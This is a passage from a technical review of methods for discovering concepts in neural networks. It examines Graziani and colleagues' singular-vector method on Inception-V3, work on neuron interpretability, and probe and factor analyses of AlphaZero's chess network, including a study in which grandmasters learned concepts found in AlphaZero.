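Other methods relax these conditions. *Independent component analysis* looks for directions along which the amounts are statistically independent. Leemann and colleagues show that it can recover concepts whose directions aren't perpendicular, as long as the amounts are independent and at most one is normally distributed. For concepts that occur together, they propose using the gradients of the feature extractor instead, assuming that different concepts affect different pixels or affect the image in perpendicular ways.

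### Perpendicular directions and concept whitening

Graziani and colleagues first assume that concept vectors should be perpendicular, because this makes the concepts easiest to separate. They cite Chen and colleagues for this. After clustering, however, the concept vectors are generally not perpendicular. In the example, a and b have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Graziani and colleagues acknowledge the change and justify it by superposition.

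Chen and colleagues give little reason to expect concepts to be perpendicular in an ordinary network. They argue that a standard latent space may not separate concepts at all, because nobody trained it to. To solve this, they change the network with a layer called *concept whitening*, which works in two stages.

The first stage subtracts the mean activation μ and multiplies by a matrix W with WᵀW = C⁻¹, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The whitened activations have a variance of one in every direction, and no two axes are correlated. This remains true after any rotation. An SVD of the whitened activations therefore can't single out one set of axes, because all the singular values are equal.

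The second stage uses labelled examples to choose the rotation. It keeps the axes perpendicular and turns them to maximise the average value of each concept's examples along that concept's axis. The layer can replace a standard normalisation layer in a trained network, and one further pass through the training data restores accuracy. Chen and colleagues thus build perpendicular concepts into a network with the help of user-defined concepts. Graziani and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs neither the labels nor the extra layer, but without them the assumption that concepts are perpendicular lacks this support.

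Perpendicular directions can still be useful for searching. After the clustering step, the singular vectors only determine which images the algorithm compares, and they needn't be concepts themselves. In her interview with AIhub, Graziani says the method starts from singular vectors because they make it easier to isolate regions of the latent space that have a single meaning. An analyst can accept this reason without believing that the concepts are perpendicular, and can check it by comparing singular vectors with other starting points.

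The final vectors need more care because they are not perpendicular. The coefficient of a B image along a is a · b = 0.6, so the image appears to contain a good deal of concept A. To find the true amounts, the analyst has to write the activation as αa + βb and solve for α and β. In two dimensions, this is the same as taking the dot product with

a* = (1, −0.75) and b* = (0, 1.25).

The vector a* has dot product 1 with a and 0 with b, and b* does the reverse. The vector that describes what a concept adds to the activation therefore differs from the vector that measures how much of the concept is present, unless the concepts are perpendicular. The output in the example uses the measuring vector, because w = (0, 1) is parallel to b*, not to b. A concept map for b would respond to A images, but the network's output does not.

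Erogullari and colleagues make a related distinction for CAVs. The weights of an ordinary linear classifier are fitted to best separate the images, so they can pick up noise and unrelated features. Erogullari and colleagues prefer to fit a vector that describes how the activations change with the concept's label. The centroids from clustering also describe activations, but without a label or a contrast.

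The missing contrast affects the angles between the centroids. Suppose we add (10, 10) to every activation in the example, as if all the images shared a strong common response. The centroids become (11, 10) and (10.6, 10.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.998, although the difference between them is unchanged. A CAV would remove the common part by subtracting the mean of its negative set. If the analyst instead subtracts the mean of all four images, the centroids point in exactly opposite directions. The angle between two centroids thus depends on the choice of origin, so it isn't enough on its own to determine how closely the network relates the two concepts.

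## Tests of the singular-vector method on an ImageNet classifier

Graziani and colleagues tested their method mainly in layer Mixed_7b of Inception-V3, the classifier that Ghorbani and colleagues had explained with ACE. They began with classes that earlier studies had examined, including zebra, bubble and police van, and kept the highest-ranked singular vector for each. The zebra vector responded to striped coats and also to the lines of text on a restaurant menu. The bubble vector responded to round shapes and glossy reflections. Both results fit earlier findings, but familiar classes are an easy test because an observer already knows what to look for.

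### Police vans and dogs

The vector for police vans responded to tyres and police markings, but also to dogs. When the researchers clustered the images with the highest coefficients along it, the vans and the dogs formed separate groups. The group means gave two new vectors, one for the markings and one for dog fur.

The clustering helped here, since a mixture of vans and dogs would have been a misleading explanation. But it doesn't show which of the two new vectors matters to the network, because the method ranks the singular vectors before splitting them and the researchers report no separate scores for the markings and the fur. It's easy to guess that fur is irrelevant to police vans, but it would be harder to guess with two unfamiliar patterns in a microscope image. An analyst could instead compute the directional derivative of the class score along each new vector.

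Graziani and colleagues attribute the mixture to superposition and cite *Zoom In*, which describes neurons that respond to both cars and animals. That support is weaker now that Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has withdrawn its main example of superposition, a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into several dog neurons. He now considers this ordinary generalisation, because nothing later in the network uses the combination. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, he also thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both.

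The SVD itself could have produced the mixture, because its vectors point in the directions where activations are largest and must be perpendicular to each other. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so dogs probably influence many of the directions. A singular vector could then combine vans and dogs even if the network stored them on separate axes. Checking whether any single neuron in the layer responds to both would help decide between the two explanations.

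### One image in ten or one in a hundred

The journal version states that the researchers kept one in ten of ImageNet's training images, while the earlier workshop version, also by Graziani and colleagues, says one in a hundred. Yet both versions report the same figures for the human study, for covering concepts in the image and for outliers.

These figures probably come from the smaller sample. Both versions state that the method flagged 23% of the sampled images, or 0.2% of ImageNet, as outliers. Those percentages are roughly consistent with a sample of one in a hundred images, while a sample of one in ten would give 2.3% of ImageNet. The smaller sample has only about 13 images per class, which is few for estimating how important a direction is to a class.

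The workshop method also had no clustering step, so the shared results seem to describe singular vectors before any splitting. The evidence that the clustering works comes from cases like the police van and from the study of single neurons by O'Mahony and colleagues, not from the shared results.

### What thirty participants recognised

The human study had 30 participants and ten intruder questions, each about the top concept of a different class. Each question showed five images, masked so that only the 20% of each image with the highest values in the concept map was visible. Four masks came from one concept, and the fifth, the intruder, came from another. Participants found the intruder 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

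This is good evidence that the visible regions look alike to people, but weaker evidence that the vectors isolate a specific concept, because participants may have recognised the class instead. If four masks show parts of zebras and the fifth shows part of an aeroplane, the intruder is obvious whether or not the vector stands for stripes. A useful control would show participants a random fifth of each photograph. If they did almost as well, the concept vectors would explain little of their success.

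Participants also named concepts after seeing three masked images of each, and Graziani and colleagues report that everyone labelled all of them accurately. It isn't clear what "accurately" means, since a concept discovered without labels has no correct name to compare the answers with. In another task, participants accepted or rejected names that others had proposed. Agreement was above 91% for every question, and was lowest for dog breeds because participants disagreed about which animal they saw. Accepting a reasonable suggestion is easier than independently choosing the same word, as participants had to do in the ACE study.

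The study measures coherence but does not test whether the network uses a concept. A vector for blue sky could produce perfectly coherent masks without affecting any prediction.

### Football and rugby balls

The researchers also applied the method to small groups of similar classes. For football and rugby balls, they kept three concepts per class. The ball's shape was the top concept for rugby but ranked second for football, after the pattern on the ball's surface. Some maps also highlighted players' jerseys and socks, hands holding the ball, and players kicking or tackling.

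ACE, which uses a very different procedure, had already found jerseys important for basketball in the same network. This makes it more plausible that the network relies on sports clothing. But a concept map shows only where a vector responds, so testing the idea would require changing the images, for instance by removing the players.

The maps for ten dog breeds mostly highlighted the head. For beagles they also covered the tail and paws. Graziani and colleagues explain that these parts help distinguish beagles from English foxhounds, which is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

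### Covering concepts in the image

To test whether the network depends on the concepts, the researchers covered the pixels with the highest values in each concept map. Covering the most important concept severely reduced accuracy for nearly 400 of the 1,000 classes, and covering the top five did so for 962. Covering one concept was enough to severely reduce accuracy for five of the dog breeds, but the Border terrier required covering four.

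The figure of 962 is less impressive than it looks, because each mask covers a fifth of the image. Five masks that don't overlap hide all of it. If they overlap as much as random masks would, they hide

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

of the image on average. Almost any classifier would struggle with what remains. The result for a single concept is more informative, since four fifths of the image stay visible. Even so, the researchers don't report what happens when they cover a different fifth, such as a random region of the same object. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the damage is due to the concept and how much to the missing pixels.

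### Setting weights to zero

Graziani and colleagues recognise that a photograph with covered regions is unlike the training data, so they also removed concepts inside the network. For each concept vector, they found the channels with the largest components and set the corresponding weights in the layer to zero. They compared this with zeroing random weights.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on validation images |
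|---|---|---|
| None | 0.920 | 0.762 |
| Random weights set to zero | 0.890 | 0.734 |
| Top five concepts removed | 0.785 | 0.676 |

On the validation images, which the network had not seen in training, removing the concepts lowered accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and zeroing random weights lowered it by 2.8. With 1,000 validation images, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the chosen channels matter more than random ones.

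The channels with the largest components in a concept vector may matter for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, if the concept vector is v = (0.8, −0.6) and an image has the activation (3, 4), the dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the concept is absent. Zeroing the first channel, which has the largest component, still changes the activation to (0, 4). The researchers could have removed only the concept by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along v, which would leave this activation unchanged. Singular vectors also tend to have large components in very active channels, and losing those channels would hurt the classifier more than losing random ones, regardless of the concept, so a better baseline would zero equally active channels.

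The number of zeroed weights is also inconsistent. For the class "lionfish", the researchers zeroed 204 of 2,048 weights, about 10%, and kept 1,844. They describe this as a cut at the 80th percentile, which would remove 20%, or about 410 weights. The comparison with zeroing random weights is fair only if both tests zeroed the same number.

Covering five concepts in the image ruined the predictions for almost every class, but after the researchers removed five concepts inside the layer, the network was still right about two thirds of the time. Zeroing the weights may have left parts of the concepts intact, and hiding so much of the picture may have caused most of the damage in the first test.

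### Singular vectors compared with neurons

The SVD is only worth doing if its directions are easier to interpret than individual neurons. Graziani and colleagues tested this by counting the clusters among the top images for neurons and for singular vectors in Mixed_7b. Most singular vectors had one cluster, while many neurons had at least two. One singular vector had three clusters, of babies, teddy bears and necklaces.

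These counts depend on the distance threshold, so a comparison across a range of thresholds would be more convincing. Treating one cluster as one concept is also risky, because a single cluster means only that no large gap divides the images. The last of the 2,048 singular vectors capture very little of the activations. The images with the highest coefficients along them may be close to a random selection, and could form one diffuse cluster without having anything in common. The human study doesn't rule this out, because it covered only ten highly ranked vectors.

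The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between 100 concept vectors and the neuron axes. The similarity was always below 0.5, so they concluded that the vectors don't align with single neurons. This threshold is too high. In 2,048 dimensions, a random direction rarely has a similarity above 0.1 with any axis, so a value of 0.4 would mean that the vector depends heavily on one neuron.

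The researchers kept one vector for each class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it is unclear why there were only 100 vectors. They may have used only some of the classes, or many classes may share a vector. The CDISCO toolkit has a function that lists classes with the same direction, so some classes evidently do. A vector that ranks first for ten classes can't show how those classes differ.

In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) also compared neurons with principal components, using AlexNet, an older image classifier. They generated a series of images along each component and each neuron, and showed 22 participants the series in the correct order and in a random order. In every layer, participants were better on average at recognising the correct order for components than for neurons. In one layer,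 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance, while 2,782 neurons were needed to account for the same share. PCA chooses its directions to capture the most variance, so this result was bound to favour the components.

Principal component analysis (PCA) can still miss simple properties. In their earlier paper *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey and colleagues built artificial edge filters that differed in frequency, angle and phase. PCA failed to find the angle, but independent component analysis (ICA) found all three properties. In the first layer of InceptionV1, PCA missed two of seven expected properties, and ICA found both. The researchers suspect that PCA missed properties because it requires its directions to be perpendicular. They identified the properties by looking at generated images, and warn that people are more likely to notice a change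 they expect. Expectations can therefore affect the results even when an algorithm finds the directions.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the human judges with a score for how similar a direction's top five images are. In an early layer of a ResNet50, directions from k-means scored higher than neurons and principal components. This supports clustering more than it supports the SVD. They chose an early layer because their image-similarity measure agreed best with human judgements there, so the result may not hold for a late layer like Mixed_7b.

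Neuron axes also aren't arbitrary. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) randomly rotated the axes of an AlexNet layer and counted how many visual concepts matched an axis. The number fell as the rotation increased. Singular vectors are not random rotations, but this result makes neurons a serious baseline.

### New evidence that neurons are readable

Research on language models in late 2026 has strengthened the case for neurons. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and 7% have two related ones. He calls these figures approximate because they depend on how an analyst counts weak activations and what counts as one thing.

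*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Explanations based on neurons were as sparse as those based on the learned directions. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of another language model's neuron activations for each prediction, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

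It is still hard to understand how so many neurons work together. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. For each piece of text, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. According to the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

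The percentages don't carry over to Inception-V3, which is a different kind of network with a different task, but one lesson about method does. Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron they describe adds the name "John" both in text about the Gospel writer and in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Someone who clustered the texts that activate this neuron might count two unrelated concepts, although the neuron adds the same name in both cases. The cluster counts in Mixed_7b have this weakness because they use only the images that activate a direction. An analyst could also trace how later layers use each neuron before calling it polysemantic.

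Cammarata's results on vision networks are more relevant, but they concern InceptionV1 and improved versions of it. Inception-V3 is a later design, so its neurons could be easier to interpret than InceptionV1's. But the only direct evidence on Mixed_7b comes from O'Mahony and colleagues, who found that most of the neurons they analysed there were polysemantic to some degree. They also relied on the activating images, so it is unclear how much an analyst of this layer gains by using singular vectors instead of neurons.

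### Outliers in the training data

Graziani and colleagues also propose using the directions to find unusual images in the training data. They flag images whose coefficients lie far from those of most other images. The flagged examples they show include a drawing of a weasel that the network classified as a comic book, a blurry safety pin classified as a can opener, and a close-up of ants on wood classified as a cliff. Another photograph shows both a shovel and a lawnmower, but only "shovel" counted as correct.

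These are real problems that a dataset's maintainers would want to know about. The examples don't show how common such problems are among the flagged images, and the accuracy figures suggest only a small difference:

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flagged with the discovered vectors | 0.90 |
| Flagged with a random neuron or direction | 0.92 |
| Training images not flagged with the discovered vectors | 0.93 |

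Nine out of ten flagged images were classified correctly, and random directions did almost as well at finding difficult ones. The method also has limited practical benefit on training data, because anyone can already list the network's errors by comparing its answers with the labels. It would be more useful to know whether the method finds bad images that the network classifies correctly, which accuracy can't measure.

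Some of the reported numbers conflict. One hundredth of ImageNet is about 12,800 images, and the 23% that were flagged come to about 2,900. At an accuracy of 0.90, the network would have misclassified about 290 of these, but the researchers report 184 errors. That would mean an accuracy of 0.94, higher than the 0.93 for images that were not flagged. They also describe the 184 errors as 1.8% of the sample, which would make the sample about 10,200 images and the accuracy on flagged images 0.92. The number of errors may be the mistake, since the accuracies of 0.90 and 0.93 fit the overall training accuracy of 0.92.

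The flagging rule is also unclear. The researchers isolate "10%" of the representations outside the *interquartile range*, which contains the middle half of the values. Half of all images lie outside this range along any direction, and the researchers don't explain how they choose among them or combine several directions to get 23%.

The workshop version adds a check on 1,000 validation images. The method flagged 22% of them, and the network's accuracy was 0.73 on these and 0.78 on the rest. The difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers also estimated the network's uncertainty by running it with different neurons randomly switched off. Average uncertainty was higher for flagged images (2.13) than for the others (1.96), as expected, but the researchers don't report how much the values varied.

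### A test on criminal records

To show that the method works on data other than images, the researchers applied it to a network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The network uses COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records and demographic information about nearly 19,000 defendants. The features with the most weight in the three discovered concepts were age, the number of prior arrests and the length of previous detentions.

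The researchers then used the concepts to rank the input features and compared the ranking with those of six other explanation methods, using two measures. PGI is the change in the prediction when they disturb the features that a method ranks as important, and PGU is the change when they disturb the unimportant features. A good ranking has a high PGI and a low PGU.

| Method | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|
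| Concept discovery | 0.268 | 0.0026 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.324 | 0.106 |
| SHAP | 0.274 | 0.194 |
| Gradient × input | 0.254 | 0.216 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.240 | 0.238 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| LIME | 0.232 | 0.247 |

Graziani and colleagues write that their method outperforms LIME and the gradient-based methods. That is true for PGU, but the gradient-based method SmoothGrad has a higher PGI, and SHAP has a slightly higher one.

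The very low PGU is also suspicious. For the six other methods, the two measures add up to between 0.43 and 0.48, so a method that scores higher on one scores lower on the other. For concept discovery, the sum is only 0.27. The researchers took the other results from a public leaderboard and computed only their own, so a difference in settings might explain the gap. Running all seven methods with the same code would show whether it does.

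### Use by other researchers

In a 2023 interview with AIhub, Graziani named healthcare, biology and chemistry as the next areas for the method, because it might reveal patterns there that nobody has defined yet. No other group appears to have published a replication, and there seem to be no medical or biological applications so far. The public code may be one obstacle. It supports Inception-V3, ResNet50 and a network for tabular data, but its documentation still lists the function that would run the whole method as "to implement".

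Later research has used other techniques to find concepts without labels. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn a pair of directions for each concept in a vision network and use them to explain predictions and correct errors. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, warns that concepts found without labels are often abstract and hard to put into words. *MedConcept* (2026) addresses this by using a sparse autoencoder to find directions in a medical image-and-text model and matching each one to a term from a medical vocabulary. Doctors then don't have to name every direction, but the method can only produce names already in the vocabulary.

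## AlphaZero: labelled and discovered concepts in one chess network

ImageNet classifiers learn from labels that people chose, so their training already contains human concepts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess system, learned only by playing against itself, without any human games, and it plays better than any human. Researchers have looked for concepts in it, first with a list of known chess ideas and then without one.

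AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an expected result. The search procedure, *Monte Carlo tree search*, uses the network to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero chooses a move. The main part of the network has 20 layers. Each layer produces 16,384 activations, arranged in 256 channels with one value per square of the 8 × 8 board.

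### Probes for 209 chess concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network represents concepts that chess players know. They define a concept as a function, specified in advance, that assigns a number to a position. Their longer 2021 preprint of the same title lists 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote rules for scoring features such as mobility and king safety. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

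A computer can apply these functions to any number of positions, so the researchers didn't need annotators or example images. But Stockfish's programmers decided what "king safety" means. McGrath and colleagues call this choice arbitrary, since other engines and individual grandmasters would judge some positions differently.

For each concept and layer, they trained a *linear probe*, g(z) = w · z + b, to predict the concept's value from the activations z. The vector w is much like a CAV, except that the researchers use it for prediction and compute no TCAV score. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero, and tested them on 30,000 others. For concepts with a range of values, the test score is

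r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the mean. Yes-or-no concepts have a score of 0 at 50% accuracy and 1 at 100%, so a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

The researchers repeated this for copies of the network saved during a million training steps. They also trained probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, because some concepts, such as the number of pieces on the board, are easy to read off the input.

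| Concept | How the score changed |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score for the position | Very low early on, rising after 16,000 steps; above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards by 64,000 steps |
| The opponent threatens checkmate in one move | Rises through all the layers |
| Threats to pieces | Peaks in an early layer, then falls sharply |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as one's bishop | Low in every layer |

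Many concepts became easier to predict at around 32,000 training steps, shortly before AlphaZero settled on standard opening moves. Within the trained network, the scores typically rose until about layer 10 and then levelled off. If a score falls in later layers, the network may have used the information and then discarded it, or it may store the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who examined only the last layer could therefore wrongly conclude that AlphaZero ignores threats. Graziani and colleagues mostly examined one late layer of Inception-V3, so their method could also miss intermediate concepts.

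### What a probe cannot show

Like a CAV, a probe may detect something that usually accompanies the concept, and a high score doesn't show that the network uses the information to choose a move.

Researchers would normally separate two correlated concepts by changing only one of them, but the rules of chess often prevent this. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen to safety puts the king in check, so "can capture the queen" and "in check" change together. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

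Low scores are also ambiguous. "Threats" combines which pieces are in danger with how much each danger matters, so the network could detect every threat but weigh them differently from Stockfish. The penalty on the weights can also make the probe miss information. If a channel marks the queen's square whenever the queen can be captured, a probe with few weights may use only the squares where this happens most often.

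The probes' errors revealed something the list of concepts had not covered. The researchers looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 cases where the probe favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. This is probably because Stockfish searches further during exchanges, so its scoring function can ignore an imminent capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to look ahead. The explanation is convincing because the errors showed such a clear pattern in the first combination of concept, layer and training step the researchers tried.

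McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict AlphaZero's expected result. After 128,000 steps of AlphaZero's training, a regression that used only the differences in piece counts gave weights close to the pieces' conventional values. AlphaZero's evaluation of the pieces therefore agrees with human experience. But this regression uses the board and the network's output, not its activations, so it doesn't show how the network computes its evaluation.

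### Factors found without labels

The researchers recognised that a fixed list of concepts could make them miss anything not on it. They therefore also split the activations with *non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF), which approximates a matrix that has no negative entries as the product of two smaller matrices that also have none.

They treated each square of the board as a separate data point with 256 activations, one per channel. The 64 squares of 10,000 positions gave a matrix with 640,000 rows and 256 columns for each layer. NMF approximates every row as a sum of 36 shared patterns, called factors, in different amounts. With three channels and two factors, for example, a square might have the activations

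(2, 1, 3) = 2 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1).

Drawing the amounts on the board shows where each factor is active. The averages that Graziani and colleagues use don't keep the location. Each of the 20 layers had 36 factors, so there were 720 to interpret.

McGrath and colleagues describe several factors that correspond to chess ideas. One group represents the player's available diagonal moves, and another the opponent's. In the first layer, these cover moves of at most three squares, because each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares. A factor in layer 3 counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. Another seems to mark good moves for the player, including capturing an undefended queen. These interpretations fitted most of the randomly selected positions that the researchers published, but McGrath and colleagues consider an interpretation definitive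 only after a quantitative test.

Most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. This may be because the number of factors is wrong, the values no longer correspond to the squares they are drawn on, or the factors are too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier layers.

Graziani and colleagues remark that the vectors from this analysis could not be directly associated with high-level concepts. This is fair for most later factors, and even the readable ones concern possible moves, not strategic ideas such as king safety. But it is too negative about the analysis as a whole. Counting the attackers of a square is a concept that players use, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that NMF found multiple factors that people can interpret.

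Neither the labelled nor the discovered concepts explained much of what the later layers do. Most scores for the labelled concepts stop rising halfway through the network, so the researchers infer that their list mainly covers the earlier layers.

### Candidate vectors from AlphaZero's search

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched those later layers for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. They were interested in plans, so they compared sequences of positions instead of single positions.

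They selected positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale of playing strength, so it should score about 61% against the other. A concept that explains the disagreement is probably one AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, the search provides the continuation that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers worse. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred and the worse continuation. Schut and colleagues look for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute entries, ‖v‖₁, such that

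v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The concept is then at least as present at every step of the better plan as in the worse one. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. They also add inequalities from worse continuations that branch off later. Finding the concept vector is a *convex optimisation* problem, for which standard algorithms reliably find the best solution.

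As printed, the inequalities also allow v = 0, which has the smallest sum. A working version must therefore require some minimum difference, such as 1. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the differences z⁺ₜ − z⁻ₜ at two steps are (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The vector (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) gives a difference of 1 at both steps, and its entries add up to 0.8. The vector (0.5, 0, 0) also gives a difference of 1 at both steps, but its entries add up to 0.5, so the algorithm chooses it. Minimising the sum favours vectors that use few neurons.

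The worse continuation serves the same purpose as the negative set in a CAV. AlphaZero's search supplies it, so nobody has to collect examples, but the researchers decide how much worse it must be and how far to follow it. Two continuations can differ in many ways at once, and a single position provides few constraints on a vector with 16,384 entries. Many candidate vectors therefore represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filter them in two stages.

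### Teachability as a test of a concept

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, so someone who learns it should be able to use it on a new task. To test this, they collect *prototypes*, which are other positions where the same vector v satisfies the inequalities, and split them at random into a training set and a test set.

The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that already plays chess but chooses the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the test positions. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished version's move probabilities on the training set and counted how often the two chose the same move on the test set. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

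In the paper's examples, students improved faster on a concept's test positions when trained on its prototypes than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played the test positions as well as AlphaZero would have after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. The test positions were new to the student, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

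The prototypes must therefore have something useful in common, but it needn't be one specific concept. Students trained on prototypes also did better on *random* positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes may be better training material, perhaps because they require more careful play. A stricter test would train one student on each of two concepts and check whether each student improves more on the concept it was trained on. Another useful test would compare v with other vectors that satisfy the same inequalities for the original position, since the vector's only role here is to select the prototypes.

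The student has AlphaZero's architecture and much of its training, so it may also find easy what a person could never learn.

### Novelty measured with singular vectors

The second filter uses SVD to test whether a concept belongs more to AlphaZero's games than to human ones. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through AlphaZero and first compared the *rank* of the two activation matrices. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, which is the number of dimensions the activations span.

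| Where the rank was measured | Human games | AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 20 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 | 86 | 88 |
| Layer 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 |

Layers 20 and above are in the parts of the network that compute the two outputs. The researchers chose layers 19 and 23, where AlphaZero's games occupy about 5% and 3% more dimensions. They treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. It is very rough, because a layer in superposition can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, and an unusual position can add a dimension without containing a useful idea. The researchers note that the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games, which suggests that greater variety on the board doesn't explain the difference. But familiar pieces in unfamiliar combinations could raise the rank in later layers without raising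 it in the input.

To score a single concept, they compute the singular vectors of each matrix and test how well the first k can reconstruct v. Let hᵢ be the singular vectors from human games and aᵢ those from AlphaZero's games, all in the latent space. The score is the reconstruction error with the human vectors minus the error with AlphaZero's. Since the vectors in each set are perpendicular and have length one, this equals

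[(a₁ · v)² + … + (aₖ · v)²] − [(h₁ · v)² + … + (hₖ · v)²].

Schut and colleagues store positions as rows, so the required vectors are the columns of V in the decomposition UΣVᵀ. The published formula uses U, but a column of U has one entry per position and can't be compared with v.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, v = (0.6, 0.8), a₁ = (0, 1) and h₁ = (1, 0). With k = 1, the score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the concept appears new. With k = 2, both sets cover the whole plane and the score is 0. Human games also contained the direction, but less prominently.

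Schut and colleagues accept a concept only if its score is positive for every k they test. This is stricter than testing a single k, but the test still mostly compares prominence unless k comes close to the 7,857 dimensions that human games occupy in layer 19. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first stage, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Scoring the same vectors against two separate samples of human games would show how often a concept passes by chance.

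The score is also a limited measure of human knowledge. Both matrices contain AlphaZero's activations, so the human matrix describes how AlphaZero represents positions from human games, not what the players understood. Grandmasters may know an idea that rarely occurs in their games because good opponents prevent it, and they may reach positions without noticing the most important feature.

### Four grandmasters

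To find out whether people could learn the concepts, Schut and colleagues worked with four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. An earlier preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that Vladimir Kramnik was one of them. Kramnik also co-wrote the study by McGrath and colleagues, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's style well.

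Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they solved four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

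| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would be right if the last phase had also had 16 puzzles. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

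The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 is too small, because it would be about 0.32 even if the 13 changes were as close together as the counts allow. The gain would still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the result is much less certain than the reported error implies.

The published article describes no control group, so although the players chose AlphaZero's moves more often, they may not have learned these particular concepts. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player might just expect the right move to be quiet and counterintuitive. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level search for such moves anyway. Each phase also had only four puzzles per concept, so differences in difficulty could also have affected the results, even though the puzzles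 were divided randomly.

A larger group of grandmasters would be hard to recruit, but the same four could have served as their own control. Each could have studied half of their concepts and then solved new puzzles on all the concepts. A greater gain on the studied half would be evidence that learning the concepts helped, while an equal gain would suggest a general change in approach. The researchers made a similar comparison with the student networks, which they also tested on random positions.

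Even if the players improved only on the concepts they studied, that wouldn't show what they had learned. They might have picked up a simpler rule that happens to give the right move in most of the prototypes. A failure to improve wouldn't show that a concept is meaningless either, because four examples may be too few to learn it from.

### Plans that were not on the list

One puzzle shows what this approach can find. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

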